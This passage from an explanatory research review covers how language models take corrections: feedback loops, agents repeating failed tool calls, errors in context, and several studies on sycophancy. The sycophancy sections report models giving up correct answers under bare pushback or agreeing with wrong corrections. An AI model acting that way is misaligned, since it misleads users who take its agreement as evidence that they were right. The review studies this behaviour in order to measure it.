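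The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning and added one sentence claiming that its second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70 percent, the added sentence always changed its first choice. When that probability was at least 95 percent, the sentence still changed the first choice 62.5 percent of the time. A neutral sentence did so in fewer than 10 percent of cases. Changing the model's activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move only 3.6 percent of the time, no more often than a random change did.

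This helps explain why a user might get better results by having a model restate a rule before it acts. It also means that a false statement in the reasoning can lead the model to the wrong action. Gemma had written that green had the highest score, and that sentence was in its context when it chose green. The infinite scores a few lines earlier weren't enough to prevent that choice.

Timing may matter too. In a subset of 1,276 grid decisions, the model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The reasoning text explicitly settled on the move in 753 of these decisions, and the preference had almost always stabilised before that, typically more than 500 tokens earlier. The added sentences could still change the model's preference, but its own later reasoning didn't. A correct reminder of the user's rule might therefore have little effect if the model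 writes it late and doesn't use it to reconsider what it is about to do.

Another approach is to train a model to write a plan and then follow it. Wang and colleagues did this with small agents that answer questions about scientific papers. On one benchmark, their 3-billion-parameter agent scored about as well as much larger models. The score combines accuracy with the number of steps, so it doesn't measure how often the agents departed from their own plans.

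Most of the evidence here comes from older models. Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 date from 2024, and gpt-oss-20b from 2025. Steerling-8B is from 2026, but Basu and colleagues used it to test changes to its internal concepts, not the effect of reasoning text. The study of software terms included Claude Opus 4.6, also from 2026, but didn't test whether models acted on their conclusions. Schmied and colleagues found the same reluctance to explore in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so it isn't unique to Gemma. They expect their findings to hold for larger models, but say this still needs testing on the most capable ones.

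## Models given nearly complete corrections

When Gemma chose green, nobody told it that its own scores meant it should choose a button it hadn't tried. In *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did tell models where they had gone wrong, up to ten times per problem, using explanations written by a model that had access to the right answers. The models improved a lot, but they still got some problems wrong after the last round.

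### Up to ten rounds of feedback

The procedure uses two models, a solver and a feedback model. If the solver answers a question wrongly, the feedback model receives both that answer and the correct one, then explains the mistake. The solver tries again with all its earlier answers and all the feedback in its context. This repeats until the solver answers correctly or has used ten rounds.

In the paper's example, Michael has 58 golf balls, loses 23 and then loses 2 more. The solver calculates that 35 are left after the first loss, but then subtracts 2 from 58. After receiving feedback to subtract from 35 instead, it answers 33 on the next attempt.

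The feedback was not supposed to include the final answer, and software replaced the answer with the word "masked" wherever it appeared anyway. The solver therefore still had to finish the problem itself.

The solvers were three Llama models from Meta and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was tested with and without extended thinking (a setting in which it writes long reasoning before answering). GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the feedback. There were nine tests: two of mathematics, two of trivia, three multiple-choice exams and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one of them in base 16. "Nearly complete" describes the feedback on some tests better than on others, because GPT-4.1 mini had a full worked solution for the mathematics, the multiplications and GPQA, a hard science exam, but only the final answer for the other four tests.

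Jiang and colleagues also tried giving the Llama models less help. In one version, they told the solver only that its answer was wrong. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, Llama 4 Maverick ended with 14 correct answers in this version and 22 (73.3 percent, or 26.7 points more) when it had GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, so the model was clearly using much of the information in them.

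### Where accuracy levelled off

Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds, then more slowly. Jiang and colleagues compared the final level with a target, the accuracy an ideal model would reach if it used all the feedback. They appear to have calculated the target by sorting the unsolved problems by cause. For example, if a solver left 20 of 100 problems unsolved, and bad feedback or a faulty question explained 5 of them, the target would be 95 percent.

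Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percent below the target on AIME and 3 to 8 percent below it on GPQA. On ordinary multiplication, both versions of Claude became nearly perfect. In base 16, no model got above 20 percent, although the feedback included the partial products and hid only the final sum. (The target was lower there too, because the feedback model also made mistakes in base 16.)

The target assumes that a solver which takes in the feedback can also finish the problem. That is reasonable for the golf ball problem, where only one subtraction remains. But a model that learns it has named the wrong person in a trivia quiz may not know the right one, and good hints might not help. Its failure would count towards the shortfall even if it had fully accepted the correction.

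This explanation is much weaker for multiple-choice questions. GPQA and MMLU, another of the exams, have four options per question, so a solver that never repeated a rejected option would get every question right within four attempts, even by guessing. Jiang and colleagues found that the models often kept returning to the same one or two options. When they did, they failed to use even the simplest part of the feedback, which was that those options were wrong.

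### A quarter of the rectangle

In one of the printed examples, the solver, Llama 4 Scout, accepts a correction and then gives the same wrong answer. The problem is to find the probability that a random point inside a rectangle ABCD is closer to the centre, O, than to any of the four corners.

The correct answer is 1/2. The rectangle can be divided into four equal quarters that meet at O. Within each quarter, the points equally far from O and from the nearest corner lie on a line through the quarter's centre. Any line through the centre of a rectangle divides its area in half, so half of each quarter is closer to O.

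Scout's first answer was 1/4, on the grounds that the region closer to O is a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. In the feedback, Scout was told that this was wrong, and that each boundary is the perpendicular bisector of the segment from O to a corner and generally runs at an angle to the sides.

Scout said yes when asked whether it had updated its understanding. It restated its mistake correctly and mentioned both the perpendicular bisectors and the angled line. It also began its second attempt with the bisectors, but then claimed that they enclose a square whose side is half the rectangle's shorter side, and again answered 1/4.

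That answer doesn't even follow from the new argument unless the rectangle is a square. In a rectangle measuring 2 by 1, the supposed region would have sides of 1/2 and an area of 1/4, which is one eighth of the whole. Scout had adopted the vocabulary of the correction and changed the shape, but it kept the old answer. (Natangelo's chatbot, by contrast, changed its answer and kept the underlying mistake.)

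Scout may also have written its second attempt without its restatement of the correction in context, in which case the restatement could not have helped. Scout gave the restatement in response to a separate prompt, and the published template for the next attempt, which the researchers may have used here, includes only the earlier answers and the feedback. In the grid experiment, reasoning text placed just before the action strongly affected the action, so Scout might have done better with the restatement in its context.

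### Bad feedback and unused feedback

Jiang and colleagues had another OpenAI model, o4-mini, classify Claude's failures by cause. Two people checked samples of its classifications and agreed with them 96 percent of the time. The table gives each cause's share of the unsolved problems, leaving out a small remainder with other causes, such as an answer in the wrong format.

| Test | Claude 3.7: feedback not used | Claude 3.7: bad feedback | With extended thinking: feedback not used | With extended thinking: bad feedback |
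|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| GPQA | 100% | 0% | 85.7% | 14.3% |
| TriviaQA | 72.4% | 25.0% | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| MMLU Pro | 64.6% | 28.0% | 62.8% | 30.8% |

Some of these percentages are based on very few problems. A shortfall of 15 to 25 percent on AIME is about five to seven problems, and six failures out of seven would give 85.7 percent.

"Feedback not used" is also a broad category. The instructions to o4-mini describe it as a failure to "incorporate feedback properly", which could cover both a solver that ignored the explanation and one that tried to follow it but made a new mistake. A user would want to repeat the correction in the first case and break the problem into smaller steps in the second.

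In at least one printed example, the solver may have been right to keep its answer. The question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also called the Green Revolution. Scout chose wheat and cited Norman Borlaug, who bred high-yielding varieties. The feedback treated this as wrong and vaguely suggested reviewing the historical timeline, and Scout chose wheat again. Jiang and colleagues present this as resistance to feedback, but the usual history does begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, about two decades before the new varieties of rice, so the exam's answer key is at least debatable.

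### Confidence, familiarity and varied sampling

The first version of the paper ruled out overconfidence as a cause. In the published version, Jiang and colleagues report that confident answers are the ones that resist correction. The change came with a different measure of confidence, called semantic entropy. They sampled 50 answers to the same prompt, grouped those with the same final answer, and calculated

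$$H = -\sum_i P(C_i) \log P(C_i)$$

where $P(C_i)$ is the estimated probability of group $i$. If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is 0. If the model is split evenly between two answers, $H$ is about 0.69. For the most consistent models and questions, feedback repaired almost none of the initial errors. At higher entropy, it repaired roughly 40 to 80 percent of them.

However, the prompt for these samples already included the feedback, so low entropy means that the model kept giving the same answer after receiving the correction. If that answer is still wrong, low entropy is close to being the resistance itself, and we can't infer from it whether confidence before the feedback caused the resistance. An older measure in the appendix, based on the average probability of the tokens in an answer, did not consistently predict how much feedback would help.

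Other explanations had less support. Llama 3.3 was no harder to correct about people and things with popular Wikipedia pages, so familiarity with a topic doesn't seem to explain why models resist correction. Longer calculations weren't harder to correct either, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones. The models also didn't share one set of impossible questions, since all three Llama models failed on only 30 of the 163 MMLU Pro questions that at least one of them never got right.

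The researchers also tried to stop the repetition by raising the temperature, a setting that makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked. The answers became more varied, but hardly any more of them were correct. A method that worked better was to have the model write 25 answers each round, after which the software discarded any that repeated an earlier failure and picked one of the rest at random.

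Accuracy still fell short of the target on every test. On some GPQA questions, all 25 answers presumably repeated options the model had already tried, since otherwise it would soon have run out of wrong ones. Where the method helped with multiple-choice questions, some of the improvement came from the software eliminating options for the model.

Models might repeat their old answers because those answers stay in the context next to the feedback. The next section discusses this kind of copying in agents. Jiang and colleagues say they have no definitive explanation of the mechanism.

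### Correcting without outside information

Solvers in this study received feedback only when they were wrong, and the loop stopped as soon as they were right. This gave them an advantage they would lack in an ordinary conversation, because they could not change a correct answer to a wrong one.

In an earlier study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had models review their own answers to reasoning problems without any hint of whether those answers were right. Performance generally did not improve, and sometimes it fell. They also noted that some earlier reports of successful self-correction had used the right answers to decide when a model should stop revising. The models they tested are now old, but their point about the method still applies, because telling a model to try again only when it is wrong gives it valuable information about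 its answer.

Newer papers disagree about how much a model can do with a challenge that contains no information, such as "Are you sure?". *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that such challenges made models abandon correct answers but did not repair wrong ones. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that they can work as feedback if the model has enough space to reason before answering again. Perhaps the results differ because of the kinds of questions asked. *Not One Belief* studied conversational question answering, including short factual answers. A model can redo a sum it got wrong, but it has little to recalculate when it misremembers a date.

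A specific correction helps more. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised flawed responses with and without a user's feedback. On naturalistic data, feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70 to 89 percent for a large model and from 26 to 53 percent for a small one. The large model evidently found most of the problems without feedback, so a successful repair doesn't show that the user's correction made the difference.

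Models can also go wrong before anyone corrects them. Philippe Laban and colleagues, in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), split complete instructions into pieces and revealed them over several messages. Performance fell by an average of 39 percent across six kinds of task. Models often guessed at the missing details, attempted a full solution too early, and then relied on it after later messages had made it wrong. Those messages added requirements, while the ones in Jiang and colleagues' study explained a mistake, but both experiments left the model's earlier attempts in its context. Models did nearly as well with the pieces combined in a single message as with the original instructions, so a user in this situation can gather all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

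### What agreement is worth

Jiang and colleagues asked solvers whether they understood the feedback, and the solvers answered yes more than 95 percent of the time. They answered yes more than 96 percent of the time when asked about updating their beliefs.

When a model answers yes nearly every time, its answer is little help in predicting which corrections it will use. Suppose half of the corrections succeed on the next attempt and the model answers yes 95 percent of the time. Even if it answered yes before every success, it would also have to answer yes before 90 percent of the failures. The chance of success after a yes would therefore be at most about 53 percent, compared with 50 percent overall.

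Users may also read too much into a model's agreement. It is often weak evidence that their correction was right, because models also accept wrong corrections, which is a form of sycophancy. In an invented example, a user thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a correction is right, and the model agrees with 95 percent of right corrections and 80 percent of wrong ones. As with the agents' apologies, the ratio of the two rates determines how far the odds move. Agreement turns even odds into 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2 to 1, a probability of 54 percent. Disagreement would be much more informative. The model rejects only 5 percent of right corrections but 20 percent of wrong ones, so the odds after a rejection are 4 to 1 that the user was wrong.

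To do this calculation for a real model, we need both rates. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls the share of rebuttals that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one "regressive sycophancy", and the share that turn an incorrect answer into a correct one "progressive sycophancy". The more the second rate exceeds the first, the stronger the evidence a changed answer gives the user that the original was wrong. A test that reports only how often a model changes its answer can't distinguish a model that is good at taking corrections from one that gives in to every rebuttal.

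### How often models accept wrong corrections

The rates vary widely between models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three small models from 2024, using only questions that each model answered correctly even when the options were swapped. Pushback without any content overturned 0.8 percent of these answers for Gemma 2 9B, 10.7 percent for Mistral 7B and 38.6 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. When a user stated a wrong opinion instead, Llama changed its correct answer on 32.8 percent of the questions.

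These rates are well below the invented 80 percent. If Llama accepted 95 percent of right corrections, a figure the study doesn't provide, its agreement would raise the odds that a correction is right from even to about 2.9 to 1. But the study selected questions that the models could clearly answer, and users probably correct a model more often on questions it answers less reliably.

Huang and Zhang (2026) provide newer evidence in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, from about 760,000 tests on eleven frontier models. In each test, they gave a model a question, an answer it had committed to and one line of pushback, and compared the result with the same conversation without that line. This control is useful because a model may change its answer on a second attempt even if nobody objects. Pushback had an effect several times larger when the model was close to undecided, but it also changed answers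 the model had been certain of.

Huang and Zhang argue against giving each model a single score, because models that held firm when a user asserted the opposite answer didn't always hold firm when the user merely expressed doubt. On questions with a true answer, one model worked the problem out again and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without showing any work. When a model changes its answer, a user can look for new working that leads to it and check that working, which isn't possible if the model only says "you're right".

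According to research reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), naming a different answer usually sways a model more than expressing doubt alone, and repeated objections overturn more answers than a single one. Llama 3.1 is a partial exception, since doubt alone swayed it about as much as naming a different answer. A user unsure whether "March 14" is the right day for the summer party would therefore do better to ask the model to check the date against the invitation than to say that it must be the 15th.

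It can also be hard to tell whether a model has agreed. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) finds that, in several languages, models often use affirmative or indirect phrasing when they disagree with a false claim. An evaluator who counts replies that open with "Good point" as agreement would overestimate sycophancy, and a user who stops reading there could go on believing the claim.

Many researchers attribute sycophancy to training on human preferences, because people tend to rate agreement highly. That would fit Ammari and colleagues' study, in which students used ChatGPT more after it apologised. But the evidence reviewed in *Locating Sycophancy* is mixed. One study from 2022 found that large models already agreed with users' opinions before this training, and that the training neither added to the tendency nor removed it. A later test found little or no sycophancy in OpenAI's untuned models.

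Making models less agreeable may also make them reject correct corrections. Researchers can reduce sycophancy by shifting a model's internal activity away from a direction associated with it, much as Basu and colleagues shifted Qwen's activity to correct missed dangers. *Room to Reconsider* cites an analysis in which such a direction also affected agreement with users who were right. It also reports a similar effect on self-correction, which varied with how much the model could write before answering. A developer who tests such a change only on wrong corrections could miss this problem.

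## Agents that repeat a call that has just failed

In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, the solver's earlier wrong answers stayed in its context alongside explanations of why they were wrong. Agents usually keep failed tool calls in context too, because the harness adds each one word for word, followed by the error message, before running the model again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six small models and found that a recorded failure made every one of them more likely to write the failed call again, although the error message is supposed to make that less likely.

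In one of Gumaan's runs, a model had to convert 88 kilometres to miles and save the result in a file. It converted the distance correctly and then wrote:

`write_file(path='reports/conversion.md', content=str(54.6806))`

The harness rejected this, apparently because `str(54.6806)` is code and the tool accepts only plain values. The model then made the identical call four more times, getting an error each time, until it ran out of steps.

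### Corrective gain

Gumaan defines the corrective gain of a recorded failure as

$$G = \log P(a \mid C) - \log P(a \mid C_{\text{fail}})$$

where $a$ is the failed call, $C$ is the context just before the attempt, and $C_{\text{fail}}$ is the same context with the call and its error message added. If the gain is positive, the record has made the call less likely, as intended. If it is negative, the record has made the call more likely.

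The logarithms are natural ones, so the unit is the nat. A rise of one nat multiplies a probability by $e$, or about 2.7.

Gumaan used software to break correct calls in one of eight ways, so that every model faced the same failures. If the models had made their own mistakes, the larger ones would have made rarer and harder ones. One way was to write a date as "September 19, 2026" for a tool that needs 2026-09-19. Another was to rename an argument, for example by using `contact_name` in a contact search that expects `name`. Gumaan could then calculate how likely each model was to write exactly the same broken call, without having it generate anything.

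The gain was negative for all six models, and on at least 90 percent of the test items for each model. It averaged −17.4 nats per call, or −1.03 nats per token, so each token of the failed call became about 2.8 times as likely on average ($e^{1.03} \approx 2.8$).

Token probabilities multiply, so a small increase in each can greatly raise the probability of a whole call. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a call has 17 tokens and the record raises the probability of each from 0.33 to 0.92. The probability of the whole call rises from about 1 in 150 million to about 1 in 4. Any exact string of that length is very unlikely beforehand, so even after a huge relative increase, the model may not repeat the call.

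Gumaan therefore reports two further measures. The repeat probability is the failed call's share of the combined probability of just four calls (the failed one, the correct one and two other wrong ones). The exact repeat rate is the share of items on which the model would reproduce the failed call token for token if it always picked the most probable next token (greedy decoding). This rate was zero for every model before the failure.

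| Model | Gain per token (nats) | Repeat probability before | Repeat probability after | Exact repeats after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-135M | −1.21 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 43% |
| SmolLM2-360M | −0.93 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −0.94 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.47 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.92 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | −0.71 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 27% |
| Average | −1.03 | 0.06 | 0.54 | 19% |

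Nearly all of the exact repeats came from the three SmolLM2 models, so the average of 19 percent describes none of the six models well. The probability of a repeat rose more widely across the models, though for Qwen3 and Llama the failed call still had less than a third of the total probability.

### The string and what is said about it

The record of a failure puts the text of the call into the context, and it also adds the information that the call failed. To separate the effects of the two, Gumaan paired the same call with a neutral message, such as "Call recorded." If $C_{\text{neutral}}$ is the context with the call and the neutral message, then

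$$-G = \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}}) - \log P(a \mid C)}_{\text{effect of the string}} + \underbrace{\log P(a \mid C_{\text{fail}}) - \log P(a \mid C_{\text{neutral}})}_{\text{effect of the message}}$$

The string added 14.5 nats on average and the error message another 2.8, so the string accounts for about 83 percent of the effect. If the models had been using the error message to avoid the call, its contribution would have been negative. Gumaan suggests that it was positive because an error message often names the tool and the argument again.

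Gumaan also tried a message that the call had succeeded. Repeating the call was slightly more likely after the failure message than after the success message, by about 0.8 nats on average.

This doesn't quite show that the models ignored the messages. A sensible agent would move on to the next step after a success or after "Call recorded.", but after an error it would still have to do the same step, probably by changing a single argument in the failed call. A model that read every message correctly could therefore have a reason to write something close to the call that failed.

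Comparing the failed call with the correct one gives better evidence of harm. Adding the failure to the context made the correct call, which shares most of its tokens with the failed one, more likely by 4.3 nats. But it made the failed call more likely by 17.4 nats, a gain of about 13 nats relative to the correct call.

In a second test, three of the models had to repair short Python programs using error messages from the Python interpreter. The gain was again about −1 nat per token. This time the error messages pushed the models slightly away from the faulty program. For SmolLM2-360M, the string added 71 nats and the message took away 0.7. This resembles the syllogisms and brackets discussed earlier, where the model contained a correct computation but other components outweighed it.

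### How copying could work

Gumaan suggests that the models' copying machinery is responsible, and cites work by Olsson and colleagues (2022) on induction heads. A head is one of the many units that carry out attention in a model. An induction head finds an earlier place in the context where the current token occurred, and raises the probability of the token that came next there:

$$[A]\,[B]\ \dots\ [A] \rightarrow [B]$$

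If the context contains a failed call that begins `find_contact(contact_name=` and the model starts a new call with `find_contact(`, an induction head would favour the same wrong argument name, `contact_name`. When the earlier text is correct, the same mechanism helps a model reuse an unusual name or keep to a format.

Models also have heads that work against copying, so whether a model repeats a call depends on which heads are stronger. Gumaan cites Xu and colleagues (2022), who found that a sentence becomes more likely the more often it appears in the context. Failed calls followed this pattern. The same call was 3.3 nats more likely after two failures than after one, and 4.0 nats more likely after three. An agent already in a loop therefore has a harder time getting out, even though its context contains more error messages.

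Gumaan measured the models' probabilities and outputs, but not their internal activity. Induction heads are a plausible explanation of the results, but Gumaan didn't test this explanation.

### Changing the record

If the string is the main cause of the repetition, removing it should help a lot and a better error message should help little. Gumaan tested this on SmolLM2-135M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. The table shows how each change affected the log-probability of the failed call, compared with the usual record of the failure.

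| Change | Effect (nats) |
|---|---|
| Add a hint about the correct arguments to the error message | −0.2 |
| Tell the model not to repeat failed calls | +0.1 |
| Quote the failed call again in the error message | +0.7 |
| Move the failure to an earlier place in the context | −0.9 |
| Replace the call with a description of the failure | −16.4 |
| Replace the call and the error with "[attempt 1 failed]" | −18.6 |

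Across all six models, the description removed 76 percent of the rise in the failed call's probability. The bare note that an attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the description's wording can't explain its success. The effects of the hint and the instruction were too small to distinguish from zero. The effect of quoting the call again came almost entirely from SmolLM2-135M.

The harness can write such a description from its own record of the error, for example that a call to `find_contact` failed because the tool didn't recognise an argument name. The description keeps the diagnosis but leaves out the text of the call, which could remove something the model needs, such as the exact value it got wrong.

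Gumaan also tested a ban on repeating failed calls. The software keeps a list of these calls, and if the model has written all but the last token of one, the software sets the probability of that last token to zero. It can't block the first token, because the corrected call usually begins the same way.

These remedies matter only if they work when an agent chooses its own calls. Gumaan had Qwen2.5-0.5B attempt 24 simple office tasks, with up to six steps each and greedy decoding:

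| What the harness did after a failure | Tasks solved (of 24) | Failed calls that repeated an earlier failure | Runs that ended in a loop (of 24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the call and the error | 10 | 31% | 7 |
| The same, with an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 14 | 24% | 4 |
| Replaced the call with a description | 8 | 16% | 2 |
| Banned the failed call | 10 | 8% | 3 |
| Used both the description and the ban | 8 | 7% | 1 |
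| Deleted the failed attempt | 8 | 80% | 16 |

The ban clearly reduced repetition, and the description probably did too, but neither led to more solved tasks. In about 18 percent of its actions, the model wrote ordinary sentences where the harness expected a call, and changing the record of a failure would not fix that. In the task with the miles, the ban stopped the model from copying the failed call exactly, so it wrote the call with an extra argument made of pieces copied from the error message, which was also in its context.

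### Why a clean restart can fail

Deleting the failed attempt led to the most repetition, even though it takes the string out of the context, because it restores exactly the context in which the model made the mistake. With greedy decoding, the same model in the same context will write the same call. The first failure in a run can't be a repeat, so a run with five failed calls can have at most four repeats, or 80 percent. The rate in the table is therefore about as high as it could be, and it follows almost entirely from the decoding method.

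A model that samples its tokens at random could write something different the second time. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, assumes this kind of variation and recommends clearing the context before every retry. In Yang's model, an agent succeeds on its first attempt with probability $p_0$, and on each later attempt with a lower probability $p_1$, because the failed attempts are still in its context. The chance of success within $K$ attempts is

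$$P = p_0 + (1 - p_0)\left[1 - (1 - p_1)^{K-1}\right]$$

Clearing the context before each retry would restore $p_0$, which is always better if $p_1$ is lower. Yang uses figures from Verdent, a company whose coding agent solved 76.1 percent of a set of programming problems at the first attempt and 81.2 percent within three. If every attempt had a 76.1 percent chance of success, the agent would have solved 98.6 percent within three. Yang calculates that later attempts succeeded only 11.3 percent of the time and attributes the drop to the failed attempts in the context, but it may have another cause.

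But the problems that remain after a first attempt are usually harder, so later attempts should succeed less often even from a clean context. One agent in Yang's data did start afresh each time. It solved 33.2 percent of its problems at the first attempt and 49.5 percent within five, although five independent attempts at 33.2 percent would have solved 86.7 percent. Yang accepts that problem difficulty explains this second shortfall, but it could explain much of the first too. Yang also chose $p_1$ to make the formula match Verdent's result exactly.

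Gumaan concludes that the context has to change after a failure, and that the change shouldn't be the addition of the failed call. This fits the advice in Laban and colleagues' study to gather all the requirements into one message and start a new conversation. The new context leaves out the old attempts but contains more than the original request did.

Noise can also make the context differ between attempts. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), Zenkri and Brock had a language model work on a mechanical puzzle and made its observations less accurate. Success rose with moderate noise, by a factor of up to 2.85 according to Gumaan. The model repeated fewer sequences of actions when its observations were noisier, and runs with fewer of these loops tended to succeed more often (the correlation between looping and success was −0.69). The noise may have helped by preventing the model from seeing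 exactly the same context twice, but the correlation doesn't prove this.

### Telling a model what not to do

The instruction is harder to judge than the restart. It barely changed the probability of the failed call in the test on two models, and Gumaan concludes that it does not remedy repetition. In the 24 tasks, however, the share of repeats fell from 31 to 24 percent, though the true effect could be anything from a large reduction to a moderate increase. The model also solved four more tasks with the instruction than without it, the best result of any version. Gumaan has no firm explanation for this.

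Gumaan cites research on negative instructions to explain why the instruction left the failed call's probability unchanged. Several studies, including one by Castricato and colleagues (2024), found that naming something in a prompt can make a model more likely to mention it, even if the prompt says not to. Researchers compare this to telling a person not to think of a pink elephant. A prohibition has to name what it prohibits, and the model can then copy that name from the context.

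However, Gumaan's instruction is against repeating any call that has already failed, and it doesn't name a particular one. The simpler explanation is that the failed call was still in the context and the instruction was too weak to outweigh it.

The research on negative instructions applies more directly to a user who writes "Don't write March 14". That sentence adds another "March 14" to the context, whereas "Write 14 March" adds an example of the right format and so seems safer. Testing would have to show how much the difference matters for a current model. OpenAI's announcement about em dashes suggests that training can make a prohibition more effective.

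### Errors that lead to more errors

An agent's context can also contain mistakes that nobody has pointed out. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied the effect of such mistakes with a task that is easy at every step. The model gets a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. In each turn it gets one word and must add that word's value to a running total. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals after those two words are 88 and 57.

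Almost all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50 percent chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. If a model is right with the same probability $p$ in every turn, it has an even chance of getting through $H$ turns when

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

so 15 turns correspond to about 95.5 percent accuracy per turn, and 99 percent accuracy would give 69 turns. However, accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on.

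To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as right if it updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong. For example, if the last total should have been 57 but the history gave 60, and the next word was worth 84, they counted 144 as right.

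With a history free of errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, which Sinha and colleagues attribute to the length of the context. The drop was smaller in larger models, and those with more than 200 billion weights, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. But all of these models, including the largest, became less accurate as the number of errors in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning, and they think it comes from the same tendency that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt, since a history full of wrong totals is in effect a set of examples of giving wrong totals.

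The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to write reasoning text. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. The first is that reinforcement learning rewards a model for getting the task right, which may weaken its tendency to continue the pattern in its context. The second is that the software removed the reasoning text of earlier turns, and the models didn't refer to their previous answers in the new reasoning text. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect.

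Asking models to check their earlier totals gave mixed results. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped, but this works only when the task doesn't require the older turns. An agent that kept only its last few messages might lose the user's rules, as OpenClaw apparently did.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, tried adding the correct information instead. Qwen3-8B had to number a long series of records without writing reasoning text. Serval raised one of its earlier numbers by 10, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When the correct count appeared before every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps. In a harder version, where irrelevant text before each message kept disrupting the count, a single reminder after the first error led to a lasting recovery in only 4 of 15 runs. In this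 task, restating the correct value regularly would have worked better than correcting the model once.

### Larger models and longer reasoning

Gumaan's study is a single-author preprint, run entirely on a laptop, with office tasks and mistakes created for the study. Its largest model has 1.7 billion weights, far fewer than a commercial model. The effect weakened with size, but SmolLM2 is the only family with more than one model in the study. Its gain went from −23.9 nats in the smallest model to −13.9 in the largest. A line through all six models would reach zero at about 38 billion weights. When Gumaan left out one model at a time, that point ranged from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against using it as a prediction.

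Evidence from larger models comes from different tests. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models that write reasoning text. They gave each model a problem along with another model's wrong solution, and told it to check that solution before writing its own. The table shows accuracy on 10 AIME problems from 2024 and 13 from 2025, chosen because weaker models sometimes but not always solved them.

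| Model | 2024: no draft | 2024: one wrong draft | 2025: no draft | 2025: one wrong draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.8% | 98.8% | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.3% | 43.8% | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.0% | 41.3% | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 17.5% | 51.9% | 18.8% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost little or nothing, while the smaller models lost a lot. The drops of four to six points for the two strongest models are not very precise because there were so few problems.

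The result for Qwen3-32B seems to contradict Sinha and colleagues, who found that reasoning text protected Qwen3 models from earlier errors. The tasks may explain the difference. In the running total, the history contained only numbers, which the models could ignore while working out the answer again. Cheng and colleagues gave their models a complete argument to examine. On a number puzzle, the models' new solutions were more similar in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without one. This remained true when the prompt stated that the draft was wrong, and accuracy still dropped on most tests. Reasoning text therefore doesn't protect a model from every kind of error in its context.

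*Pigeonholing* (2026) compared the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the more recent Claude Sonnet 4.6 on spatial reasoning problems with and without an earlier error in the context. For GPT-4.1, success on a problem without the error hardly predicted success with it (a correlation of 0.13), while for Claude the correlation was 0.52. The paper takes low correlations as a sign that errors can mislead an initially confident model, but the correlations don't show how far accuracy fell.

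Larger agents do sometimes repeat calls. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, planning one step at a time, repeated at least one identical call in 30 to 45 percent of tasks on two tests. With a search tool that returned only one result, the figure was 66.9 percent. When the agent planned further ahead, the figure was 1.9 percent on one test and 5.9 percent on the other. The paper notes that the repeats often followed a failed or empty result, but these percentages include all identical calls, whatever the earlier call returned.

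*Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) used a stricter count, including only cases where an agent made the same call at least three turns in a row. It found this in 12.4 percent of one unnamed model's runs and 28.9 percent of another's. In its example, the agent typed "HEAD NORTH" three times, which could be sensible in some games. According to *SciAgentGym* (2026), a test of agents that use scientific tools, weaker models often got stuck in such loops after an error, while the best ones made fewer and better-chosen calls.

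None of these studies separates the effect of the failed call's text from the effect of the error message, so they can't show whether larger models repeat calls for the reason Gumaan found in small ones. Someone with access to a large model's token probabilities could test this with Gumaan's measurement, which takes only a few hundred runs of the model on prepared text.

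## Corrections stored in memory files or trained into the model

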